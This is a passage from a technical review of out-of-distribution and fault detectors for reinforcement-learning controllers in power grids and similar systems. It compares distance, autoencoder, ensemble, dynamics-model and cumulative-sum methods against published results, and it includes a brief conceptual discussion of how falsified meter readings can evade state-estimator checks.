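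When all the readings jumped to a new level and became more variable, density estimation scored 0.997 and Mahalanobis distance 0.981. Both also did well when an engine command got stuck (0.919 and 0.889), because the fault pushed the spacecraft into unusual states. Neither can detect delayed readings, because each delayed reading was normal a moment earlier. The best of the eight detectors scored only 0.70 on delays.

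Some faults are easier to detect from a series of recent readings than from a single one. One of the detectors calculated features such as the average, slope and variance over a recent time window. It scored at least 0.998 on added noise, on missing values, and on readings that were shuffled in time but kept their usual range. The same approach can help detect a stuck meter on a power line, because a real line's load always fluctuates a little and a variance of zero over several minutes indicates a fault. The window has to be long enough for normal fluctuations to appear, which delays the alarm.

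The window features scored an average of 0.84 across the nine faults, compared with 0.73 for density estimation and 0.65 for Mahalanobis distance. These figures come from one policy and one simulated task with eight readings, and a grid has far more.

### Why distances lose meaning in high dimensions

As the number of readings grows, a fault in one of them becomes harder to distinguish from the normal variation of the others. Suppose a meter is wrong by five standard deviations, which adds about 25 to d². With two uncorrelated readings, normal scores average 2 and the 99% threshold is 9.2, so the fault raises the score to about 27, far above the threshold. With 1,000 uncorrelated readings, normal scores average 1,000 and the threshold is about 1,107, so the same fault raises the score to about 1,025, which is well within the normal range.

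Nearest-neighbour scores have a similar problem when there are many readings. With two independent Gaussian readings, the squared distance between two random examples has a standard deviation as large as its mean. With 1,000 readings, the standard deviation is only 4.5% of the mean, so the closest stored example is hardly closer than the rest. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues warn in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) that this makes most conventional detectors fail, because noise in irrelevant dimensions hides the real outliers.

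Grid readings are closely related because the same physical equations link voltages and flows. A thousand readings may vary in only a few dozen independent ways. Engineers can therefore give each part of the grid its own detector, or compress the readings, for example with a neural network, before measuring how far they are from familiar ones.

### Measuring distance inside the policy

Zhang and colleagues use the policy network itself for this step. Their detector, which later work calls MDX, measures distances between the outputs of the policy's last hidden layer, just before the network scores its possible actions. They run the policy, collect these outputs, and sort them by the action the policy chose. Each action c then has its own mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. For a new state s with hidden-layer output f(s), the score is

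M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ · Σ_c⁻¹ · (f(s) − μ_c)

The detector measures the distance to the nearest group. In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues compressed the outputs further, to 50 numbers, and set the alarm threshold at 67.5, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom. If each group is Gaussian, at most 5% of normal states should cause an alarm.

The detector was tested on six Atari video games, with equal numbers of normal and abnormal states, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was 88% to nearly 100% accurate when the abnormal states were images subtly altered to make the policy choose its worst action. But when they were screens from a different game, its accuracy was within two percentage points of 50% in eight of twelve pairings.

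This odd result probably occurs because the hidden layer keeps only what the policy needs to choose an action. An image designed to change the action has to alter the hidden layer, but a screen from another game may produce ordinary values there. Similarly, if a grid policy has learned to ignore air temperature, its hidden layer contains no trace of it, so a distance measured there can't reveal a heatwave.

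A *robust* version did much better. It estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered subset of examples, which limits the influence of extreme ones. Its accuracy on screens from other games was above 80% in ten of the twelve pairings, but 62% and 46% in the other two. Finding this subset takes more computation.

MDX needs enough examples of every action, which is feasible for a game with a few buttons. For the grid with 66,978 possible switching actions, most actions would have few or no examples. Engineers would have to merge similar actions, for instance by substation. They would also have to refit the detector whenever they retrained the controller, because retraining changes the hidden layer.

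### Autoencoders and their two scores

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from it. Training on normal data teaches it to rebuild normal inputs accurately. The usual score is the reconstruction error

e = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

where f does the compressing and g the rebuilding.

For the two towns, a simple autoencoder could use the average of the two loads as its code and rebuild both loads as that average. It rebuilds (2, 2) perfectly. It turns (2, −2) into (0, 0), with an error of 8, so it detects the odd combination. But it also rebuilds (20, 20) perfectly, although no load has ever been near 20 standard deviations above its mean. The network has learned how the two loads relate, and this relationship also holds far outside the data. According to Mittag and colleagues, the main limitation of autoencoders is that they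 can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs too well.

Engineers can instead measure the *latent distance*, which is how far the code is from the codes of normal data. Normal codes have a standard deviation of about 1, so the code for (20, 20), which is 20, reveals the extreme load. However, latent distance misses (2, −2), because its code is 0, the centre of the normal range. In this example, each score detects the input that the other misses. Using both adds little computation, because the autoencoder calculates the code anyway.

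Training an autoencoder takes many examples of normal operation but none of abnormal operation. Checking an input takes one pass through the network. An autoencoder's alarms are harder to interpret than those of a range check, because the compressed code it computes for an input rarely corresponds to anything an operator would recognise.

### Choosing between two controllers in a particle accelerator

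In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) use latent distance to decide whether a learned controller should run. They simulate a section of a particle accelerator in which 22 magnets keep a beam narrow and smooth. If the beam becomes too wide, it hits the wall of the pipe. Adjusting one magnet affects the beam further along, so the settings have to be coordinated.

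A policy trained by reinforcement learning, in simulations with randomly varied starting beams, can set all 22 magnets at once. Its weights stay fixed after training. The alternative, *bounded extremum seeking*, needs no model of the accelerator. It makes small changes to the magnet settings, measures whether the beam improves, and keeps moving in the direction that helps. It can adapt when the accelerator changes, but with 22 magnets it may be slow or settle on a mediocre solution. To shorten the search, bounded extremum seeking starts from the settings the policy recommends.

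The detector receives the beam's width and slope in the horizontal and vertical directions at 4,000 points, or 16,000 numbers in all. A variational autoencoder compresses these into a code of three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, it also has a term in its training goal that pulls the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution around zero. If they follow that distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance is simply

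d² = z₁² + z₂² + z₃²

The policy controls the magnets as long as d² is at or below a threshold τ. Above τ, extremum seeking takes over.

Saxena and Scheinker trained the autoencoder on 680,000 of 700,000 simulated beam profiles, which they generated by randomly varying magnet settings that an expert had tuned. They then created an unfamiliar condition by moving one magnet up to a metre along the beamline. The magnets had stayed in place throughout the policy's training.

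As the magnet moved, the beam became wider and less smooth, and its codes moved away from the normal ones. Most profiles in the central cluster of normal codes had distances of roughly 2 to 4, while those with the magnet far out of place reached about 5 to 6. The reconstruction error also rose. The detector had no reading of the magnet's position and picked up the change from the beam alone.

An autoencoder with a code of two numbers instead of three rebuilt the beams poorly. The distribution of its codes was also far from Gaussian, which would have made the distance inaccurate.

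Saxena and Scheinker did not test the switch between controllers, leaving trials of the complete system to future work. They give no value for τ, and they do not report a false-alarm rate or the share of unfamiliar profiles detected. Their results show that the score rises as one magnet moves, but not that switching controllers at some score would protect the beam.

An engineer can't use the Gaussian formula to set τ, because the reported distances don't fit it well. The switching rule uses squared distances, and Saxena and Scheinker don't state whether the reported values are squared. If they are, about one normal profile in nine should score above 6, so scores of 5 to 6 would not be unusual. If they aren't, about three-quarters of normal profiles should score below 2, which doesn't match the reported range of 2 to 4. The engineer would have to choose τ from the measured distances of normal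 profiles, as Saxena and Scheinker propose.

The autoencoder and the policy also learned from different data. The autoencoder's examples all come from variations around one set of magnet settings, while the policy trained on several beamline configurations and many starting beams. The detector could therefore reject a beam that the policy handles well, or accept one that was absent from the policy's training. Fitting the detector to states recorded during the policy's training would reduce this risk.

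### What carries over to a grid

Compressing thousands of related readings into a short code should also work for a grid, whose voltages and flows are closely linked. A line outage, like the moved magnet, changes the readings. *Meta-model Neural Process for Probabilistic Power Flow under Varying N-1 System Topologies* (2025) compares seven layouts of a nine-node grid under the same distribution of loads. The voltage at one node had a clearly different distribution in each layout. A detector can therefore pick up a change of layout if it receives voltages, but not if it receives only loads.

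These differences also make a single Gaussian cloud a poor description of a grid. Operators often take lines out for maintenance, and each layout produces its own cloud. A detector fitted to one layout would raise an alarm at every planned outage. If engineers fit one cloud to all the layouts, it will also cover the gaps between them. They can instead fit a separate cloud to each common layout and use the recorded switch positions to choose between them.

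A single beam profile shows a change in the accelerator's behaviour because it records how the beam responded to every magnet along its path. A snapshot of a grid taken before a disturbance contains no such record, so it doesn't show a loss of inertia in the same way.

Collecting enough data is another difficulty. Recording 700,000 grid states at five-minute intervals would take almost seven years, and the grid would change considerably in that time. Engineers could simulate the states instead, but real readings might then look unfamiliar from the first day simply because the simulator is slightly wrong.

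### Hesitation as a warning

A policy that chooses from a list of actions already produces a possible warning signal, the *entropy* of its action probabilities:

H = −Σ π_k · ln π_k

where π_k is the probability of action k. If a policy gives one of four actions a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its entropy is 0.17. If it gives all four the same probability, its entropy is 1.39. Training makes a policy more decisive in the states it practises on, so high entropy might indicate an unfamiliar state. The score takes almost no computation and no additional data.

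Sedlmeier and colleagues tested this idea in a platform game. They trained policies on four levels each, kept the eight that achieved the maximum score, and ran them on new levels. The AUROC of the fully trained policies' entropy ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, which the researchers call unreliable. Copies saved after each policy's first training update did better, at 0.71 to 0.78. But these copies have barely begun to learn the game, so they would serve only as detectors, running alongside the real controller.

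*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) also found that a policy's entropy hardly changed when its environment did. Hein and colleagues' theorem suggests an even worse outcome for grid policies built from ReLUs, whose entropy would fall towards zero far from the training data, where there is the least basis for confidence. Entropy may also be high in familiar states where several switching actions are equally good.

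*Dropout* is another way to measure a network's uncertainty. It repeats the same calculation many times, switching off a different random selection of the network's units each time, and treats widely varying answers as a sign of uncertainty. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes this method and a variant that switches off connections instead of units. Dropout requires training only one network, but each check might take 20 or 50 passes through it.

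With basic dropout, the variance of a network's output doesn't shrink as the network trains on more data. If a unit contributes 2 to the output and is off 10% of the time, the output has a variance of 2² · 0.1 · 0.9, or 0.36, whether the network learned that contribution from 100 examples or 100,000. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this as a reason for the method's poor results. A version that adjusts the dropout rate during training should have avoided the problem, but *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that it didn't produce a usable detector either. Groups of separately trained networks did, with an F1 score of up to 0.903 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

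### Disagreement among several networks

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting weights, and often on different samples of the data. Training pushes the models towards the same answers in conditions with many examples, but not in other conditions, so disagreement between them can indicate that the situation is unfamiliar.

If each member predicts both a value and its likely spread, engineers can separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, such as gusts of wind, and more data doesn't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. For M members with predicted means μ_m and variances σ_m², the total variance is

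total = (1/M) · Σ σ_m² + (1/M) · Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first sum gives the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part.

Suppose three networks predict the loading of a line, in percent of its limit, after a proposed switching action:

| Situation | Predicted means | Predicted standard deviation | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gusty day, familiar layout | 79, 80, 81 | 9 | 81 | 0.7 | 81.7 |
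| Calm day, unfamiliar layout | 70, 80, 90 | 4 | 16 | 66.7 | 82.7 |

The two days call for different responses, but a detector that used only the total would treat them alike because their totals are almost equal. On the gusty day, the networks all predict that the loading will fluctuate, so the operator needs a larger safety margin. On the calm day, the networks' predictions of the action's effect differ, so the controller shouldn't rely on them.

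The split is accurate only if the members estimate the spread accurately, and when the layout is unfamiliar, those estimates are extrapolations too. Zhang therefore has the members predict the entire distribution of possible returns and compares these distributions with their average, which also detects disagreement about the spread. For example, if two members predict bell curves with the same mean but standard deviations of 4 and 12, the epistemic part of the formula above is zero, while Zhang's measure is 16.

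He tested it on a simulated low-voltage grid with 907 nodes, where the policy controls generators, batteries and other devices. The unfamiliar conditions included noisy and falsified readings, surges in load, and real load and weather records from elsewhere. An ensemble of 11 networks reached an AUROC of 0.986, and one of 5 reached 0.979. The simpler methods, applied to features from the policy network, did almost as well, with 0.977 for density estimation, 0.976 for nearest neighbours and 0.967 for Mahalanobis distance. High dimensionality did little to reduce their performance here, probably because the policy network had already compressed the readings.

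The ensemble had a much clearer advantage in recognising which unfamiliar conditions were harmful. Zhang ranked the test episodes by score and by how much reward the policy lost compared with a reference controller. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 for the ensemble and between −0.22 and −0.16 for the simpler methods. With violations of grid limits in place of lost reward, the correlation was 0.46 for the ensemble and at most 0.11 for the others. The ensemble's members predict the results of actions, so an odd reading that doesn't affect those results shouldn't cause much disagreement between them. The score is therefore useful for deciding when a conventional optimiser should take over, as Zhang also proposes.

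An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one network, although the networks can run in parallel. The ensemble needs no examples of unfamiliar conditions.

Its most dangerous weakness is that it can't detect errors that all the members share. If every member learns the shortcut from the earlier example of two parallel lines, all of them underestimate the remaining line's flow by half after an outage, and their disagreement is zero. Adding more members doesn't help, because they learn the same shortcut from the same data. A fault in the simulator that produced the data would also cause the same error in all of them.

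To stop the members from becoming too alike, Zhang adds a term to the training objective that rewards differences between their average predictions. But this term applies to states in the training data, so it can't ensure that the members differ in other states. Engineers can vary more than the random starting weights, for example by giving some members different inputs or training them on a different simulator. A member that calculates line flows from the physical equations and the current layout wouldn't share the parallel-line error.

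### Matching the detector to the condition

A utility will usually need several detectors, chosen for the conditions it most wants to catch. The table assumes that each detector receives only the readings available at the time, except for the window features, which also use earlier readings from the recent past.

| Unfamiliar condition | Suitable detectors | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond its past range | Range check | Policy entropy |
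| Ordinary values in an odd combination | Mahalanobis distance, reconstruction error | Range check, latent distance alone |
| Extreme values in their usual proportions | Range check, Mahalanobis distance, latent distance | Reconstruction error |
| Values in a gap between familiar groups | Nearest neighbours, density estimation | Range check, a single Mahalanobis distance |
| Too few examples to predict an action's effect | Ensemble disagreement | Policy entropy, dropout |
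| New network layout | Distance, density or reconstruction scores that include voltages and flows | Any score based on loads alone, an ensemble with a shared shortcut |
| Stuck meter | Window features | Range check, policy entropy |
| Delayed readings | None reliably | Distance and density scores |
| Lower inertia before a disturbance | None, unless the readings include an estimate of inertia | All of them |

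## Detecting that the system no longer responds as expected

A controller that works well can hide a change in the grid from any detector that only compares readings with past readings. Suppose a policy keeps the voltage at a substation steady by ordering reactive power from a group of inverters. In the training data, each megavar (the unit of reactive power) raised the voltage by 0.001 of its nominal value. Then half of the inverters fail without reporting it, and each megavar ordered raises the voltage by only 0.0005. The voltage is still too low at the next step, so the policy orders more, and the voltage soon returns to normal. The voltages are ordinary, and so are the orders if the training data contain some that large, so the failure goes unnoticed until the grid needs the group's full output.

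Since the effect of an order has changed, the detector has to check effects. Engineers give it a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the present state s and the action a, and they monitor the prediction error:

error = s′ − f(s, a)

Here s′ is the state that actually follows. Suppose the controller orders 10 megavars and the model predicts that the voltage will rise by 0.010, but it rises by only 0.005. The error is −0.005, although both voltage readings are normal.

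A change in how the grid responds can't be detected until the policy acts or something disturbs the grid. The missing inverters cause no error while the policy sends no commands. Low inertia is visible only when generation and load are out of balance, and mostly in the first moments of the imbalance, so a model that receives a reading every few seconds may miss it.

### Predicting a range of outcomes

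*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of this kind called PEDM. Haider and colleagues run the trained policy in its normal environment, record every state, action and next state, and train an ensemble of five neural networks on these records. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for every reading in the next state.

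After each action, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, or 1,000 in all. For each of them it calculates

d = (1/n) · Σ (ŝᵢ − s′ᵢ)²

where n is the number of readings, ŝᵢ a predicted reading and s′ᵢ the actual one. The score is the smallest d, so one close prediction is enough for the step to count as normal. This worked better than taking the mean, median or largest value. On a gusty day it could hide a real change, because widely spread predictions will include some that are close to almost any outcome.

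The method assumes that the present readings and the action contain everything needed to predict the next state. A grid only partly meets this condition. For example, a power plant that began raising its output ten minutes ago will continue to do so, but a single set of readings may not show the increase.

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated machines: a cart balancing a pole, a running robot and two robot arms. They changed the machines' mass, altered the policy's commands before they took effect, or pushed on one part. For severe changes, the AUROC was 0.96 on the cart, 0.93 on the runner, and 0.85 and 0.90 on the arms. For changes of about 1%, it was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but these changes reduced the policy's reward by at most 1%.

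The cart resembles the substation with the failed inverters. The cart's policy lost only 2% of its reward under severe changes. On the cart, six detectors that ignored the policy's actions had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.55. Giving the actions to two of them raised their AUROCs to about 0.65, still far below PEDM's 0.96.

Haider and colleagues also tried using the spread of the predictions as the score, without comparing them with the outcome. The AUROC fell to 0.49 on the cart and 0.48 on one of the arms, probably because the networks often made the same wrong prediction with high confidence. Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore no substitute for checking the outcome. However, it can be used to stop an action in advance, whereas a prediction error appears only after the grid has responded.

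A dynamics model also treats whatever was in its data as normal. Some generators provided too little voltage support in the Iberian blackout. If they had always done so, a model fitted to their past behaviour would have predicted the weak response correctly and raised no alarm. To catch such a shortfall, engineers have to compare the generators' response with the required level of support.

### A threshold with a stated confidence level

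*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each reconstructs the next state, with the previous state as an extra input, and the reconstruction error is the out-of-distribution score. The method is meant to flag both rarely visited states and changed dynamics.

The autoencoders don't receive the action as an input. They don't need it as long as the policy is fixed and always picks the same action in a given state. If engineers retrain the policy, they have to refit the detector.

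To set the threshold, Prashant and colleagues run the policy in its training environment for M steps, sort the resulting 5 · M errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position δ · 5 · M. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition reach the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees that the detector catches a fraction 1 − δ of unfamiliar transitions.

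That guarantee doesn't follow, because the errors used to set the threshold all come from normal operation and don't show how large the errors on unfamiliar transitions will be. Normal data can support a limit on false alarms, if the conformal method's conditions hold, but not a minimum detection rate. With δ = 0.1, the rule places the threshold just above the smallest tenth of normal errors, so a single autoencoder would raise an alarm on about 90% of normal transitions. Requiring all five to agree would reduce this to 59% if their errors were independent, but it can also reduce the detection rate. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

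The AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold, so the test results don't rely on the guarantee. On each of four simulated tasks, Prashant and colleagues ran 1,000 unchanged episodes, plus 500 with disturbed actions and 500 with randomly altered properties such as gravity or mass. Their detector's AUROC for the changed episodes was 0.73 to 0.81. It beat the better of two earlier detectors, one of them PEDM, by 0.105 on a spacecraft landing task but by only 0.015 to 0.041 on the other three. When only physical properties changed, PEDM did about as well as their detector on two of the four tasks.

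### What earlier tests left out

Earlier tests of such detectors mostly added fresh random noise at every step or changed a constant such as gravity. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) argues that real disturbances often persist from one step to the next. Dust on a robot's camera, for example, distorts a series of images in a similar way. The paper also criticizes earlier detectors for judging each step separately and ignoring the evidence that builds up over many steps.

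They built tests around noise that follows

Yₜ = φ · Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where εₜ is fresh random noise. With φ = 0, each error is independent of the last. With φ = 0.95, each carries over 95% of the one before. Another version links each error to the one two steps earlier. The noise is present from the start, including while the policy trains. At a random moment its correlation over time changes, but its overall level stays the same.

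PEDM did little better than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Its average AUROC was 0.51 on a plain noise signal, 0.59 when the noise distorted the policy's observations and 0.57 when it disturbed the machine itself. One likely reason is that a prediction made from a distorted reading carries the distortion forward, so the next distorted reading matches the prediction.

Nasvytis and colleagues propose a detector called DEXTER, which takes the last ten values of each reading and calculates hundreds of statistics from them, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An *isolation forest* then scores how unusual these statistics are. It splits the data at random values until each example is alone, and unusual examples tend to end up alone after fewer splits.

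DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 tests with correlated noise, but it scored only 0.51 to 0.70 on a robot arm whose motion the noise disturbed. On the older tests, PEDM was better for nine of ten severe changes and DEXTER for nine of ten minor ones, so Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. However, DEXTER scores each reading separately, and they didn't test noise that affects several readings together, which a single faulty communication link can cause on a grid.

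### Two statistics in place of hundreds

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep DEXTER's ten-step window and isolation forests but reduce the statistics to two per reading. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

k = c · exp(−d / w²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and the other nine, and engineers choose c and w. If a meter sticks, d is zero and k reaches its maximum. A new offset changes the mean instead.

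DEEDEE needs no dynamics model and trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. In tests with correlated noise on a cart and a robot arm, its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.96 and exceeded PEDM's in 23 of 24 cases. When the arm's physics or commands changed severely, DEEDEE scored only 0.65 to 0.72, while PEDM scored at least 0.95 in four of five cases.

DEEDEE assumes that a disturbance changes the level or short-term shape of at least one individual reading. The failed inverters change neither for long, because the policy restores the voltage. DEEDEE could supplement a dynamics model with little extra computation, particularly for detecting sensor faults, but it can't replace the model.

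### Adding up small errors

A threshold on single errors wastes information when a change is small but lasting. A *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds the errors up. Let e be the latest prediction error divided by its normal standard deviation. The test updates a running total S at every step:

S becomes max(0, S + e − 0.5)

The detector keeps a running total S of the prediction error e. At each step it updates S to max(0, S + e − 0.5), and it raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. In normal operation e averages zero, so subtracting 0.5 pulls S back towards zero, and the maximum stops it from going negative. If e starts to average 1, S rises by about 0.5 per step.

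For example, the errors 1.2, 0.3, 1.9, 0.8, 1.5, 0.6, 2.1 and 1.1 are all below a threshold of 3. With 0.5 subtracted from each error, the running total goes from 0.7 to 0.5, 1.9, 2.2, 3.2, 3.3, 4.9 and 5.5, and the test raises an alarm at the eighth error.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximate formula for the average number of steps until an alarm:

N ≈ (exp(2 · c · b) − 2 · c · b − 1) / (2 · c²)

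where b is the alarm level plus 1.166, and c is 0.5 minus the average error. In normal operation c is 0.5, and N is the time between false alarms. After a shift of one standard deviation c is −0.5, and N is the time to detection. The table compares the result with an alarm on any single error above 3, for independent errors with a bell-shaped distribution.

| | Cumulative sum, alarm at 5 | Single error above 3 |
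|---|---|---|
| Average steps between false alarms | 938 | 741 |
| Average steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation | 10 | 44 |

The cumulative sum detects the shift four times as fast and raises fewer false alarms. These figures are for errors in one direction. For errors in both directions, a single-error test gives a false alarm about every 370 steps, and a pair of cumulative sums gives one about every 469. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* also calculates the figure of 370.

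With a reading every two seconds, an alarm level of 5 produces a false alarm every 938 steps, or about half an hour, which is far too often for a control room. Raising the level to 10 extends the time between false alarms to about 141,000 steps, or more than three days, while the time to detection only doubles to about 20 steps.

A single-error threshold is still useful for detecting sudden, large changes. If the errors jump by 5 standard deviations, the next one has a 98% chance of exceeding a threshold of 3 standard deviations. The cumulative sum usually takes two steps to detect the same jump, because an error of 5 adds only 4.5 to the total. Engineers can run both tests together, as Bourazas recommends.

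The test assumes that errors are independent. If each error carries over half of the previous one, a cumulative sum designed to give a false alarm every 200 steps gives one every 38. Grid readings are strongly correlated over time, so the test should use prediction errors rather than the readings, and the model must be good enough to leave little correlation in those errors.

Subtracting 0.5 is just as important. Nasvytis and colleagues combine DEXTER with a cumulative sum that subtracts the average normal score but not the additional 0.5. With independent errors and an alarm level of 5, this would cause a false alarm about every 38 steps instead of every 938. Nasvytis and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the alarm level using whole episodes of a few hundred steps at most, but a grid controller runs for months without a restart.

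When some inverters have failed, the voltage ends up too low after an order to raise it and too high after an order to lower it. These errors have opposite signs, so they can cancel when added up. To prevent this, engineers can reverse the sign of the error for every order to raise the voltage, so that a weak response always counts as positive. When the running total triggers an alarm, the last time it was zero gives a rough date for the change, which engineers can compare with the log of switching operations and equipment faults.

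### A comparison with undisturbed runs

Prediction errors often rise and fall during a run even when nothing is wrong. For instance, a grid's load climbs steeply every morning and is harder to predict then than at night. If a tester introduces a fault just before the morning climb and compares the errors before and after the fault, a useless detector can appear to work.

When judged by the older before-and-after method, eight of the fifteen detectors in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) appeared to detect a change in runs that contained none. The paper avoids this error by comparing each score with the score at the same moment of an otherwise identical run without the fault.

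The evaluation used OOD-RL-Bench, an earlier test suite from the same researchers, with six simulated tasks and ten separately trained policies for each. PEDM's ensemble had an average AUROC of 0.917, little better than the 0.911 from the prediction error of a single network. DEXTER scored 0.905, ensemble disagreement 0.864, and a cumulative sum of the raw readings 0.740.

Mittag and colleagues recommend a detector that uses one network to predict the next state, compares each score with its normal range at that point in the run, and averages the result over 20 steps. A related method that also predicts backwards in time had an AUROC of 0.958, which was not significantly different from the recommended detector's. Averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 at the middle level of severity. Giving the related method the policy's actions added only 0.010.

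That small figure probably understates the value of knowing the action when the grid's response has changed. Three of the four faults in the main comparison distorted the recorded readings, and only the fourth, a stuck actuator, changed what the machine did after a command. The comparison left out changes to the dynamics themselves because the researchers couldn't produce suitable graded versions in every task.

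### What the state estimator already checks

The state estimator in a control room already compares measurements with a model, the network equations. The differences that remain after the best fit are called *residuals*.

Take two identical lines that bring power into a town. Each carries x megawatts, and the town uses 2 · x, ignoring losses. The line meters read 60 and 50 and the town's meter reads 100, each with a normal error of 2 megawatts. The estimator looks for the x that minimises

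(60 − x)² + (50 − x)² + (100 − 2x)²

and finds 51.7. The residuals are 8.3, −1.7 and −3.3. To test them, the program divides each by its meter's normal error, squares the results and adds them up:

J = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

Here J is 20.8. With accurate meters, J follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, which is two in this case. J would then exceed 9.2 only 1% of the time, so the estimator reports bad data.

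To find the faulty meter, the program divides each residual by its expected standard deviation. This gives 4.6, −0.9 and −2.9. The first is the largest in magnitude, so the meter on the first line is probably faulty. The other two readings are both consistent with x = 50.

The test also detects a wrong record of the network's layout. If one line trips but the computer still lists it as connected, the meters read 100, 0 and 100, and J rises to 1,250. Once someone corrects the record, the residuals return to normal, even though the policy may never have trained on that layout.

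A residual test needs more readings than unknowns. If a storm leaves only one working meter in the example, some value of x will fit its reading perfectly, no matter how wrong the reading is. The usual network equations also describe a single moment and don't include inertia or delays, so a loss of inertia doesn't change the residuals.

### Errors that fit the equations

Adding 5 megawatts to each line reading in the example and 10 to the town's reading raises the estimate of x by 5 and leaves every residual unchanged.

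This holds for any network with linear equations. Let the readings be z, the state x and the network equations H, so that z = H · x apart from meter errors. If the false part of the readings is H · c for some c, the best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residuals are

(z + H · c) − H · (x̂ + c) = z − H · x̂

which are the old ones. The full equations of an alternating-current grid are nonlinear, but false readings can fit them too if they match another possible state of the grid.

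An ordinary fault can produce such errors. If someone enters a wrong conversion factor and the software multiplies all three readings by 1.1, true values of 50, 50 and 100 become 55, 55 and 110, which still add up. An attacker who knows the equations and controls enough meters can produce the same kind of error deliberately. Changing only one meter in this example would be detectable because its reading would no longer match the other two.

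A dynamics model can catch these errors if they start suddenly, because it would not predict a jump of 10 megawatts in the town's load. It has trouble with slow changes because it starts each prediction from the last reading, which is already false. Suppose an attacker raises the town's reading by 0.1 megawatts per step and changes the line readings to match. If normal prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, the average error shifts by only 0.05 standard deviations. The cumulative sum with an alarm level of 5 then takes about 620 steps on average to raise an alarm, hardly less than it would take to raise a false alarm without an attack. By that time the reading is 62 megawatts wrong.

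PEDM's results show the same weakness. Its AUROC for drifting sensors was between 0.57 and 0.87 on six of seven simulated machines and perfect on the seventh. Slow falsification is easier to catch with a source that doesn't depend on the affected meters, such as a load forecast based on the weather and the calendar. The gap between the readings and the forecast keeps growing, so the cumulative sum eventually crosses its alarm threshold.

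### Telling the causes apart

Mittag and colleagues point out that a large prediction error may come from an abnormal event or from a situation the model simply predicts badly. Engineers can often tell the two apart by how the errors change over time, which readings they affect and whether they depend on the controller's action.

| | Sensor fault | Changed plant | Poor prediction model |
|---|---|---|---|
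| Readings affected | Usually one meter, or several that share equipment | Several readings with a physical connection | Any |
| Link to the controller's actions | Usually none | Often grows with the size of the action or disturbance | Depends on the situation more than on the action |
| Residuals in the state estimator | High if other meters can check the reading | Normal if the recorded layout is right | Normal |
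| Errors on old records from similar conditions | Normal | Normal | High |

Different sensor faults produce different patterns of prediction error. A constant offset causes one large error when it begins and then almost none, because the model starts each later prediction from an offset reading. A drifting meter causes a small error at every step. A stuck meter causes an error whenever the reading should have changed.

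For the failed inverters, engineers can measure the response directly. Let Δv be the change in voltage after an order of a megavars. Over recent steps, the best estimate of the effect per megavar is

b = Σ (a · Δv) / Σ a²

Suppose each voltage change has a random error of 0.005. After ten orders of 10 megavars, up or down, the estimated voltage change per megavar has a standard error of about 0.00016. The drop from 0.001 to 0.0005 is more than three times that error, so ten orders give good evidence that the equipment has changed. If every order were for 1 megavar, it would take about a thousand to reach the same confidence.

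The comparison with old records only works if some of them cover similar conditions when the equipment was healthy. If none do, as on the first day with a new combination of outages, engineers can't easily tell whether the equipment has changed or the model is poor. A small test command might show which, provided the grid has enough margin to absorb an unexpected response.

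## Setting the alarm threshold and judging a detector

A detector produces a score, and engineers set the threshold at which that score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar conditions but also interrupts the controller more often in ordinary conditions. The best threshold depends on how rare unfamiliar conditions are, how quickly they do harm and how serious each interruption is.

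### What AUROC hides

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal intervals in which the detector raises an alarm. The *missed-detection rate* is the share of unfamiliar intervals in which it raises no alarm, and the *detection delay* is the time from the start of a fault to the first alarm. All three depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar interval scores higher than a random normal one. It is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds that no control room would use.

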